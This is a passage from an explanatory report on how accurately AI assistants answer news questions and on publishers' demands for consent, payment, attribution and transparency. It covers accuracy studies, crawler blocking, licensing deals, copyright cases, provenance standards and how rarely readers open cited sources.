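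The Stanford-led researchers also compare their results with RealTimeQA, an earlier test on current events. The best systems scored roughly 60% on RealTimeQA in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. On the newer test, the best models scored about 95% in February 2026. The comparison is loose because the older questions came from weekly English-language news quizzes. But the gain is large, and search engines had less time to index the news behind the newer questions.

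Tests that count errors in different units are especially easy to confuse. The Stanford-led team counted single details, Forum AI counted whole answers with at least one error, and Xu and colleagues counted claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in Google's summaries, but 58% of the summaries contained at least one such claim. A headline writer could therefore describe the same summaries as 89% reliable or 58% flawed. The difference in units probably explains much of the gap between the 5% error rate for the best models in the February test and Forum AI's 30%.

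The tests also disagree about which assistant is best:

| Share of answers counted as wrong | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-led test, ordinary questions, February 2026 | 15% | 4% (Flash), 6% (Pro) | 10% | 5% |
| Stanford-led test, altered questions, February 2026 | 81% | 45% (Pro) | 54% | 30% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 9% | 25% | 41% | 43% |

In the Stanford-led test, ChatGPT came last of the four assistants and Grok came near the top. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT came first and Grok came last. NewsGuard's August 2025 round put Claude well ahead of ChatGPT. The companies changed their models between these tests, and a model that picks the right option may still make mistakes when it writes several paragraphs. Readers cannot rely on any one of these rankings to find the most accurate assistant for news.

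The results are good evidence that assistants with web search have become much better at finding a specific fact in the day's news. They also seldom refuse questions now. There is weaker evidence that their full written answers contain fewer errors than in mid-2025, because no one has repeated the BBC/EBU study with the same or comparable questions.

In 2026, chatbots still had several of the faults that the broadcasters described, including giving old figures as current, misattributing quotations, citing pages that did not support the text and answering confidently when wrong. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report, which concluded in February 2026 that models recalled facts better than a year earlier, but that even leading ones still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".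 The companies have released newer models since most of these tests, and those may do better.

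## Whether permission and payment make answers more accurate

The campaigners link accuracy to permission and payment, and they are partly right. Models in the Stanford-led test correctly answered far more questions about the day's news when they could search, so assistants do need access to current reporting. But the campaign's demands would improve answers only if AI companies handled licensed articles better than unlicensed ones, or if licences gave the companies good reporting that they cannot get now.

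### How a publisher refuses access

Most publishers that refuse AI crawlers do so through robots.txt, a file of requests that websites have used since 1994 and that crawlers can ignore. Each rule names a crawler and the parts of the site it should stay out of. A publisher can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away with two lines, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing every page. A publisher that wants to stay in ordinary search engines has to list the AI crawlers one by one. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) counted 63 of them in *Is Misinformation More Open?*

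A firmer method is to refuse the crawler's request. A crawler gives a name when it asks for a page, and the server can return an error instead of the article. But crawlers can give false names, so many sites leave the blocking to a network company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Cloudflare blocks bots by default unless their operators have shown that they identify themselves honestly.

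In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's Lee and Becker sort AI crawlers by purpose. Training crawlers collect text for future models. Search crawlers build an index that an assistant can consult later, and agents fetch a page while someone waits for an answer. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each (GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User), so a publisher can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

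If a news outlet refuses to let an AI company train on its articles, this affects only the company's future models. It probably does little harm to answers about this week's news, because no finished model has learned that news. If the outlet refuses to let the company retrieve its articles, it disappears from answers as soon as the crawler complies. This also removes the original report at the stage where most errors about recent news arise. "No consent – no content" applies the same rule to training and retrieval, although refusing retrieval affects accuracy far more.

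Google makes the choice harder because its main crawler, Googlebot, serves both ordinary search and AI Overviews. Publishers can use a robots.txt instruction called Google-Extended to restrict some uses of their work in Gemini, but Googlebot still collects pages for AI Overviews, according to Hobo Web's *Cloudflare’s AI block could shut out Google next week*.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September its customers' blocks on training would also shut out crawlers that combine training with search, including Googlebot. It then dropped that plan. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the replacement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, in which a site can refuse training and remain in search. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour such refusals. Microsoft plans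 for Bing to follow in early 2027, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). The same article reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites block training, while under 1% refuse search crawlers. Because the new rule covers training, it does not by itself keep an article out of an AI Overview.

### Where refusals fail

Blocking AI companies works when they respect the block. In *The New Readers*, ElBermawy (2026) analysed 31 million AI citations and the robots.txt files of 105 news publishers. Blocking had no effect on Grok, DeepSeek or AI Overviews, which together produced about half of the news citations in the sample. His firm, Goodie, works in marketing for AI search, but the BBC's experience is consistent with his findings. The BBC has tried to block AI companies, and when IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools, ChatGPT and Gemini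 never used the BBC, while Perplexity used it in 36% of answers and AI Overviews in 52.5%.

A chatbot can also reach a blocked publisher's articles through copies on other sites. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited one of its articles from Yahoo News, which had republished it. No crawler setting can prevent this, so the publisher would have to change its contracts with the sites that reprint its work.

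### What the Tow Center found about licensing deals

The USA Today example comes from the best-known test of whether licensing deals help. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran the test in February 2025, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published it in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

The researchers chose 20 publishers, some with licensing deals and some suing AI companies, and picked ten articles at random from each. They gave each of eight AI search tools an excerpt from every article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task should have been easy, because they used only excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results when searched on Google.

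The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but signalled doubt in only 15 answers.

Deals with AI companies did not reliably make answers more accurate. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, has a content partnership with OpenAI, and the newspaper allows OpenAI's search crawler. ChatGPT still identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts, and it gave no link for that one. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version linked to republished copies of the Tribune's articles in three of ten answers. Time, which had deals with both companies, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately, although none of the two companies' products got all ten of its excerpts right.

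Refusing access also did not reliably stop chatbots from identifying a publisher's articles. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. The free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which blocks Perplexity and puts those articles behind a paywall. Perplexity may have ignored the block, or it may have found the same passages quoted elsewhere.

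The test shows that a deal does not guarantee a correct citation. It is weaker evidence that deals make no difference, because the researchers used only ten excerpts per publisher, ran each query once, and described individual partners instead of comparing average scores for publishers with and without deals. They also tested whether a tool could identify the source of a passage, not whether it could report the contents correctly.

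A contract gives the AI company the right to use a publisher's articles, and sometimes a direct feed of them, but it might not improve citations because the assistant still has to pick the right article out of everything it can search. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told CJR that the AI companies intended to present partners' work accurately but had not committed to being right every time. Without that commitment, a publisher that objects to errors can do little except complain or decline to renew.

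### Newer studies count citations, not errors

More recent research by OtterlyAI and PressRanger measured how often assistants cite licensed publishers, using 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, the average news page from an OpenAI partner received 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 for a page from a publisher without a deal.

The deals may not be the cause. Pages from the same partners also received 46% more citations across all seven AI platforms in the study, most of which have no stake in OpenAI's contracts. That total includes ChatGPT, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that OpenAI signed publishers that any assistant would cite often. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* gives the same warning. Seven of the ten news sites that assistants cited most in that study were OpenAI partners.

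A deal has a more direct effect on how an answer looks. Buttle (2025) reports in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* that OpenAI's partners get large feature boxes in some answers, and that people click through to these partners almost seven times as often as to publishers without agreements. This helps the publisher and makes checking easier for the reader, but it does not make the summary above the box more accurate.

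No published test appears to have measured whether assistants make fewer factual errors when they use licensed articles. Researchers could test this by asking assistants about one publisher's reporting before and after it signs a deal, and asking the same questions about a similar publisher that has not signed.

### Whether blocking leaves assistants with worse sources

Requiring consent could even make answers worse, if careful publishers refuse access and careless ones do not. Refusals already follow this pattern. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable ones shut out at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the share of reliable sites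 doing so was 23%.

Propagandists want AI companies to use their work. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, appear in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use to train AI models.

These findings cover only what assistants can read. The report most often cited on what they use is *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, Euronews, July 2026). It covers a study in which the British think tank Demos tested five models, in English, German and French, on 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate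 part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The study did not show that publishers' blocks caused any of this. Its researchers blamed the way the operation builds its pages to look authoritative to machines. Miller, who led the work, adds in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that 98% of the pages they audited were fully open to AI crawlers. But few newspapers, whether or not they block AI crawlers, would have written about some of the more lurid claims, such as one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. OpenAI also objected that the researchers had tested a retired model through its developer API.

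The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, blames paywalls and crawler blocks for chatbots citing state-aligned media. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions in late 2025 on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. They found state-aligned media among the sources in 57% of answers. That figure depends heavily on counting Al Jazeera, the third most cited source, as state-aligned propaganda, which many journalists would dispute. A less contentious finding is that the Russian outlets Pravda and TASS were among the sources for 20% of neutrally worded questions about Ukraine. FDD did not compare answers with and without access to the blocked newspapers, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

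The audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* offers better evidence of how bad sources get into chatbots' answers. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network. Those citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts on details that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered, a gap the researchers call a data void. Full Fact's trial is consistent with this, since chatbots often gave corrected answers once a fact check was online.

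A block could also create a data void, but only if every careful outlet covering the subject refused access. One publisher's refusal rarely creates a void around a big national story. With the BBC missing, ChatGPT's top sources in the IPPR test were the Guardian, Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times, and GB News appeared in 3% of answers. Readers lost some variety and the country's most trusted outlet, but the replacements were mostly reputable. The danger is probably greater for local news and smaller languages, where a single newsroom may be the only careful source.

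The campaigners reply that publishers would rather license their work than withhold it. Owen Meredith, who heads Britain's News Media Association, told IPPR that trusted journalism "enables AI to be accurate and up to date". If AI companies paid careful publishers, those publishers would have less reason to block them, and assistants would have better material to draw on. Licensing is a good way to fill in missing sources, provided it reaches far more publishers than it does now, but it wouldn't stop assistants from misreading the sources they have.

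Digiday's *Why some publishers are flipping their position* describes outlets that once blocked every AI bot and are now reconsidering, without waiting for a licence, as AI platforms send them more visitors.

### What publishers are paid, and which ones

OtterlyAI's *News Publishers With OpenAI Deals Get +48% More AI Citations on ChatGPT* (2026) counts 91 confirmed deals between AI companies and news publishers since 2023, one reportedly worth up to $50 million a year. The three main payment methods give AI companies different incentives.

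Large publishers usually negotiate a fixed fee, sometimes with a variable part on top. The AI company pays the fixed part whether it uses the articles well, badly or not at all, so this payment method does the least to reward accuracy.

Under payment per use, the bill depends on what the assistant reads or relies on. In 2025 Cloudflare opened a marketplace where sites can charge a crawler for each visit. Charging for every page makes it more expensive for an assistant to check a second source. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a different scheme that would pay publishers when their content shapes an answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). That scheme would require a record of which sources went into each answer, which attribution also requires.

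Revenue sharing gives publishers part of what the assistant earns. Perplexity has run such a programme since 2024. NewsGuard brought its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, to five European countries in September 2026. The chatbot draws only on about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists rate as generally reliable. Participating publishers receive a share of revenue when an answer cites them, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. Outlets that help promote the service also get half of the subscription revenue from readers they introduce, or about €4 a month from an €8 subscription. NewsGuard has not disclosed how much it pays per citation.

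NewsGuard AI comes closest to what the campaign wants, since it combines payment, visible sources and a promise of accuracy. But any gain in accuracy would come from choosing the sources and checking claims against NewsGuard's database of known falsehoods, not from the payment. NewsGuard now sells a competitor to the chatbots whose error rates it publishes, which is a reason for someone outside the company to test NewsGuard AI.

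Most publishers have no deal. Buttle counted about 40 OpenAI partnerships by October 2025, most of them with large English-language media companies. Small, independent and non-English outlets had been largely excluded. According to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces that more publishers could join.

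OtterlyAI and PressRanger found 314 web domains belonging to licensed publishers, far fewer than NewsGuard's 12,000 sources. Although those sources include hospitals, universities and government sites as well as newsrooms, an assistant restricted to licensed news would still lose most of the reliable outlets it can read today. A strict consent rule would therefore conflict with the campaign's demand for plurality unless it came with a collective licence, which IPPR also recommends.

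### How many readers publishers lose

The case for payment rests partly on the website visits that AI answers replace. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. The summary may not explain the whole gap, because searches that trigger one may differ from the rest. The figures also cover all kinds of searches, not just those for news.

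News sites have lost a lot of traffic, but the cause is harder to establish. The analytics company Chartbeat recorded a fall of about a third in visits from Google search to news sites worldwide in the year to November 2025, but Google also changed its ranking and other features in that time. The Association of Online Publishers' figure for premium British sites in the first half of 2025 is much smaller, at 7.1%, so the result depends heavily on the sites and the period. According to IPPR, publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic over three years, but they have an interest in the answer.

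Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote in an internal message that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the message became public in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Turley's statement is opinion rather than measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's public argument that ChatGPT helps readers find publishers.

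### Copyright law in the United States

Turley's message could count against OpenAI in court because judges consider harm to the publishers' market when deciding fair use. Davies and Guaglione report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (2026) that the unsealed material, some of which concerns access to paywalled articles, could also strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks.

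The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the case now covers 10.8 million works from several publishers. In early November 2026 it was awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports the publishers' argument that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, and that putting an article online does not imply a licence to copy it. The United States government sided with the companies on training, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

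The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agreed, publishers would gain bargaining power over retrieval, where access to their reporting improves accuracy most.

A win for publishers could still make answers less accurate in one respect. Copyright does not cover facts, so an assistant reduces its legal risk by paraphrasing, even though quoting is the most faithful way to report what a source says.

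Earlier rulings concern books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims, but the settlement did not set a price for training. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that better evidence could often defeat a fair use defence. A New York judge considered answers built from news in November 2025. She allowed publishers including Condé Nast and the Guardian to pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied too much of their articles, but did not decide whether they would win.

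### Copyright law in the EU and Britain

It is disputed whether the EU's exception for text and data mining, which rightsholders can opt out of, covers the training of generative models. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court ruled that the exception did not apply to memorised copies. That reasoning would help a publisher only if a model trained on its articles can reproduce them.

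In a case closer to news, a Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice in April 2025 to consider a Hungarian publisher's complaint that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. The questions concern both the chatbot's training and its answer, including whether the answer infringes the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their work. That right does not cover links, very short extracts or bare facts.

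British law is stricter because its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, but a publisher may struggle to enforce it against a model trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes image generators, but dropped its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the photographs. In December 2024 the government had proposed allowing commercial training unless owners opted out, and in January 2026 Meredith was still urging ministers to rule that out.

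## What transparency would require and whether readers would use it

Like Getty, news publishers have trouble getting evidence, since they can rarely see which of their articles an AI company has copied or what it did with them. The campaigners want more transparency, which covers four things a company could do independently of each other: disclosing a model's training data, identifying crawlers, publishing error rates for each language and market, and showing the sources of each answer.

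### Training data

None of the five principles explicitly requires companies to disclose training data, but without disclosure a publisher cannot find out whether a company has respected "no consent – no content". A list of the websites in a training set would show a newspaper whether the developer had copied its site, but only a searchable copy of the text would show which of its articles the developer used, including any copied from other sites.

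Compiling a list of training data costs little compared with training a model. The bigger burden is legal and commercial, because a detailed list gives publishers evidence for a copyright claim and shows competitors how a developer chose its data. The big companies mostly describe their data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and text from users, although EU law now requires a public summary.

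The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, has shown that fuller disclosure is possible by publishing the training data of its OLMo models. Its OLMoTrace tool searches that data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. But a match does not prove that the model got the wording from that passage, and a fact restated in new words produces no match. Disclosing training data would therefore help publishers enforce their rights much more than it would help readers check answers.

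### Crawlers

The consent principle depends on publishers knowing who operates a crawler, and for what purpose, so that they can refuse it or charge for access. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity publish the names of their main crawlers and the internet addresses they use, which a website can compare with a visitor's address. A crawler can also sign its requests cryptographically, and a signature is harder to fake than a name. These measures require little from a company, but it loses access to some pages once publishers recognise its crawler and block it.

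The system relies on companies declaring every crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising some of its crawlers as an ordinary browser to get round blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Even when a company declares its crawler, a publisher learns only that the company fetched a page and its stated reason for doing so. The publisher's records also don't show copies that the company took from another site or from a public archive such as Common Crawl.

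### Error rates by language and market

The BBC wants AI companies to show how their assistants process news and how many errors they make, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. Archer and De Tender later asked for regular results for each language and market. Such figures would help people who never check an answer. A Finnish reader, for example, could see whether an assistant makes more mistakes in Finnish than in English.

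Reliable figures would be expensive, because each language needs its own large sample. The BBC/EBU study had at most 30 core answers from each assistant for each set of questions. If 20% of an assistant's answers contain a serious error, a sample of 30 gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. To reduce the margin to 3 points, a company would need

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 683 answers

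in each language. For the study's 14 languages, that comes to about 9,600 answers for a single assistant, compared with 2,709 for all four in the original. AI judges could do much of the grading, but people would have to check the judges in every language.

Assistants also give different answers to the same question. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites earlier research on Google searches that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an AI Overview appeared when researchers repeated a query. A company would therefore have to ask each question several times.

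AI companies publish scores on general tests when they release a model. But the four companies whose assistants the broadcasters tested do not appear to publish error rates for news, broken down by language and market. A company that did could choose easy questions, so an outside auditor who kept the questions secret until the test would produce more trustworthy figures.

### Sources in each answer

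AI companies already provide some of the transparency that the attribution principle asks for. OpenAI said that ChatGPT displays citations and direct links when it searches the web, according to City AM. That statement doesn't cover answers that the model writes from training alone. Adding a link is easy once an assistant has fetched a page, but checking that the page supports the sentence citing it takes more computing and delays the answer. A user who follows the link also leaves the company's product.

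The most detailed account of what the broadcasters want comes from Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which the BBC and EBU published with their study. A good answer to a news question, in their account, has four components:

- accuracy, including the exact words of any quotation;
- enough context, including relevant points of view and how certain each claim is;
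- a clear distinction between fact and opinion, with opinions attributed to the people who hold them;
- appropriate sources for all the key claims, which readers can easily open and check.

The Toolkit also divides the faults that reviewers found into 38 types, and one answer can have several of them. Eight types concern accuracy, four direct quotes, three context, two the confusion of opinion with fact, and one editorialisation. Six are operational problems, such as an over-confident tone, a reply in the wrong language or a refusal to answer a legitimate question. The other 14 concern sourcing, which was also the most common problem in the study. Four of them matter most for checking an answer:

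| Sourcing fault | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| No source | Copilot made several claims about Viktor Orbán in an answer to DW and gave no sources |
| Irrelevant source | Asked by Ukraine's Suspilne why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity linked to an article about a band's Eurovision costumes |
| Source that does not support the claim | ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF precise figures on Chinese exports that were in neither of the cited sources |
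| Invented link | ChatGPT sent Canada's CBC to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", which does not exist |

Other types require more judgement. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy. Those sources may well give the correct dates, but the reviewer objected that the answer left out the constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to stay in office. In an answer to the BBC about Greenland, Gemini cited another Gemini conversation as a source.

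Yezza and colleagues count citing a paywalled page as a fault because readers cannot easily check it. This creates a difficulty for the campaign, since the standard suits public broadcasters, whose websites are mostly free, better than the subscription newspapers that are also supporters. An assistant could lose marks for linking to a newspaper's exclusive story, even if it credited the story correctly.

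### Marking an answer sentence by sentence

The invented rail strike from the discussion of errors can show how a reviewer would use these categories. The newspaper gave 17 March as the start date and quoted the workers' leader as saying "we were left with no choice". Someone asks an assistant about the strike and gets six sentences:

| Sentence | Linked page | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rail workers will strike from 17 March. | The newspaper's report | No issue |
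| 2. They backed the strike by 82%. | The same report | The source does not support the claim, because the report gives no percentage |
| 3. Their leader said they "had no alternative". | The same report | Altered quote |
| 4. The train company has offered a 4% pay rise. | None | Key claim without a source |
| 5. The last strike went on for nine days. | An article about a new station café | Irrelevant source |
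| 6. Buses will replace trains on most routes. | An address on the newspaper's site that has never existed | Invented link |

The reviewer would then check other sources to see whether sentences 2, 4, 5 and 6 are true. Sentence 2 has a sourcing fault, and if 82% of the workers did not vote to strike, it has an accuracy fault as well. The reviewer would also have to decide how serious each fault is. The altered quotation might be minor, since it keeps the original meaning, while the invented link could mislead a reader about what the newspaper had published.

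Five of the six sentences have a link, so the answer looks well sourced. Researchers often use two measures to check sourcing. Citation recall is the share of sentences that the cited pages fully support, which here is one in six. Citation precision is the share of links that support the sentence they accompany, which here is one in five.

An answer could score 100% on both measures and still be wrong, because the cited pages may be unreliable. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity cited the Dutch site De Speld without mentioning that it is satirical. Several links can also lead back to a single source. RTBF's reviewer complained that assistants presented dispatches from the news agencies AFP and Belga as the broadcaster's own reporting. If three outlets print the same dispatch, a reader who sees links to all three may assume that three newsrooms confirmed the fact.

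### What provenance standards can prove

In its November wording, the campaign asks for provenance as well as attribution. The best-known technical standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which the BBC, Microsoft, Adobe and three other companies founded in 2021, mainly with pictures, video and sound in mind. A publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of the file. It adds the hash to a record of who made the file and how they edited it, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash, which won't match the recorded one if someone has altered the file.

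This method works for copies but not for summaries. An assistant might turn "Rail workers have voted to strike from 17 March" into "Train staff will walk out on 17 March". The meaning is nearly the same, but the hash is completely different, as it would be if the assistant had wrongly written "3 March". The signed record proves what the newspaper published, but someone still has to compare the two sentences to see whether the paraphrase is faithful.

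Provenance is more useful for direct quotations, because a program can check whether the exact words appear in the signed article. An AI company could also sign a record of each answer, with a hash of every page the assistant fetched. If a newspaper later corrected its report, a reviewer with copies of both versions could tell which one the assistant had read. However, reviewers would have to trust the company to list every page, and the record would not show which page each sentence came from.

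A watermark can show that a text is AI-generated, but not where its facts came from. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes a model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the text.

Readers may care more about simpler details. In the BBC's audience research, which included six online workshops with 36 people, summaries seemed more solid when they clearly showed the publisher, author, publication time, updates and working links. A cryptographic signature would only make these details harder to fake, and an assistant can display them without one.

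### How many readers open the sources

People say they open sources far more often than tracking data suggest. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered six countries. A third said they consistently click through from AI answers in search results, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Pew's browsing study recorded almost 69,000 Google searches, and when an AI summary appeared, people clicked on a source in it 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

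The two figures measure different things in different places, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a third of people clicked on a source in half of their searches, the overall rate would be about 17%. The BBC's survey of 2,000 UK adults, which measured how quickly people agreed with statements, found a similar gap between principle and practice. While 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, only 38% instinctively said they would question an AI summary.

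Even when people know that researchers are watching, they don't often check a chatbot's references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), which included a user study of several chatbots, found that fewer than 25% of participants' interactions on any system involved hovering over or clicking a reference. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were generally satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

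Across 27 markets in 2026, the Reuters Institute found that only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But those percentages include people who do not use the services for news, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for it. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that a little over 40% of chatbot news users say they click through regularly, although rounding means the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. The share of all respondents who regularly click through from chatbots is still small for publishers, at 1% in Britain and 8% in South Korea.

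In the same survey, chatbot users who clicked on links were less likely to want more detail (51%, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users) and more likely than either group to want to verify the news or learn about its source. Links are therefore useful to a minority who doubt an answer.

Frequent use may weaken the habit of checking. According to Reeves, the Ipsos survey for the Association of Online Publishers found that about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode monthly finished their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. The survey cannot establish cause, since people who dislike opening links may simply prefer AI Mode. A fifth of those aged 25–35 said they would definitely need to click on a news link, compared with 15% of those aged 18–24 and 8% of those aged 55 or over.

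### Whether a familiar name makes an answer more believable

A cited source can affect readers who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations significantly more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

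The result for random citations is the more informative of the two because the researchers controlled what people saw. But participants chose whether to check, so checking may have reduced their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

The publishers' survey suggests that the source's name matters as well as the link. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in the UK. Reeves reports that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. He concludes that people's view of the cited brand determines whether they trust the answer.

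That conclusion goes beyond the survey's evidence. People who trust established institutions may trust both the BBC and ChatGPT, without trust in one causing trust in the other. To measure how much a brand adds to trust, researchers would have to show the same answer to randomly chosen groups and change only the name of the source. Ding and colleagues' experiment makes a brand effect plausible, but it tested the presence of citations rather than a news outlet's reputation.

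A trusted name can also discourage people from checking. Almost half of those who completely or somewhat trusted a source said they would click on at least one link. But 32% of those who completely trusted it said they would stop at the AI answer, close to the 35% of those who completely distrusted it. Reeves sees a dilemma for publishers, whose reputations make the answer believable enough that some readers never visit their sites. Those readers may also be misled if the assistant has misreported the outlet.

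People use these tools more for speed and ease than for reliability. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey of 2026, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources, according to Simon. Yet 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. Displaying sources more prominently may do little to change the behaviour of people who want speed and already trust the answers.

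### Links as evidence for other people

A sceptic could argue that source links do most readers more harm than good, because they add credibility to answers that hardly anyone checks. The evidence on clicks and random citations supports much of this objection, which is a good reason to judge a company by whether its links support its answers rather than by how many links it displays.

The campaigners can reply that researchers and publishers also use links. Xu and colleagues could check Google's summaries only because Google showed which pages it had cited. IPPR could count how often each outlet appeared in AI responses, and found the Telegraph in just 4% of ChatGPT's answers. NRK could tell that Gemini had invented links to its site because the answers showed the addresses. With such evidence, a publisher can make a specific complaint that a regulator can test.

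A few careful readers can protect others when everyone sees the same text, as newspaper readers do. If a million people saw one search summary and 1% opened a source, 10,000 people could notice a mistake. But a chatbot may write an answer that only one person sees, so other users can't catch its mistakes. This makes regular testing by outsiders more important.

Auditors need more than visible links, because an assistant may draw on pages it does not cite, or cite a page that had no influence on the answer. A company could log the pages the assistant fetched and the passages it passed to the model, and give auditors access to the logs. Users' questions can be private, but auditors could enter their own instead. The logs would also help auditors tell whether an error began in the search or in the writing.

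Companies could also do more of the checking before an answer appears. A second program could compare each sentence with its cited page and remove or flag unsupported claims. It would miss some errors, reject some correct sentences, and add cost and delay. But it would help the many readers who never open a link, and companies could include its results in the error rates that the broadcasters want them to publish.

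## Whether companies will act without being compelled

AI companies could add such checks and publish the results without a change in the law. The campaigners hoped that many endorsements would persuade the companies to act, but there was little sign of this by December 2026, 13 months after the launch.

### What the campaign has achieved

The best-documented support still comes from the four other associations whose endorsement the EBU announced in May 2025, before the campaign was named. Since November the organisers have sought individual endorsements, partly at industry events. Coverage of the campaign does not appear to give a total, so it is hard to tell whether it has the support of "enough organisations", as Corbin hoped it would.

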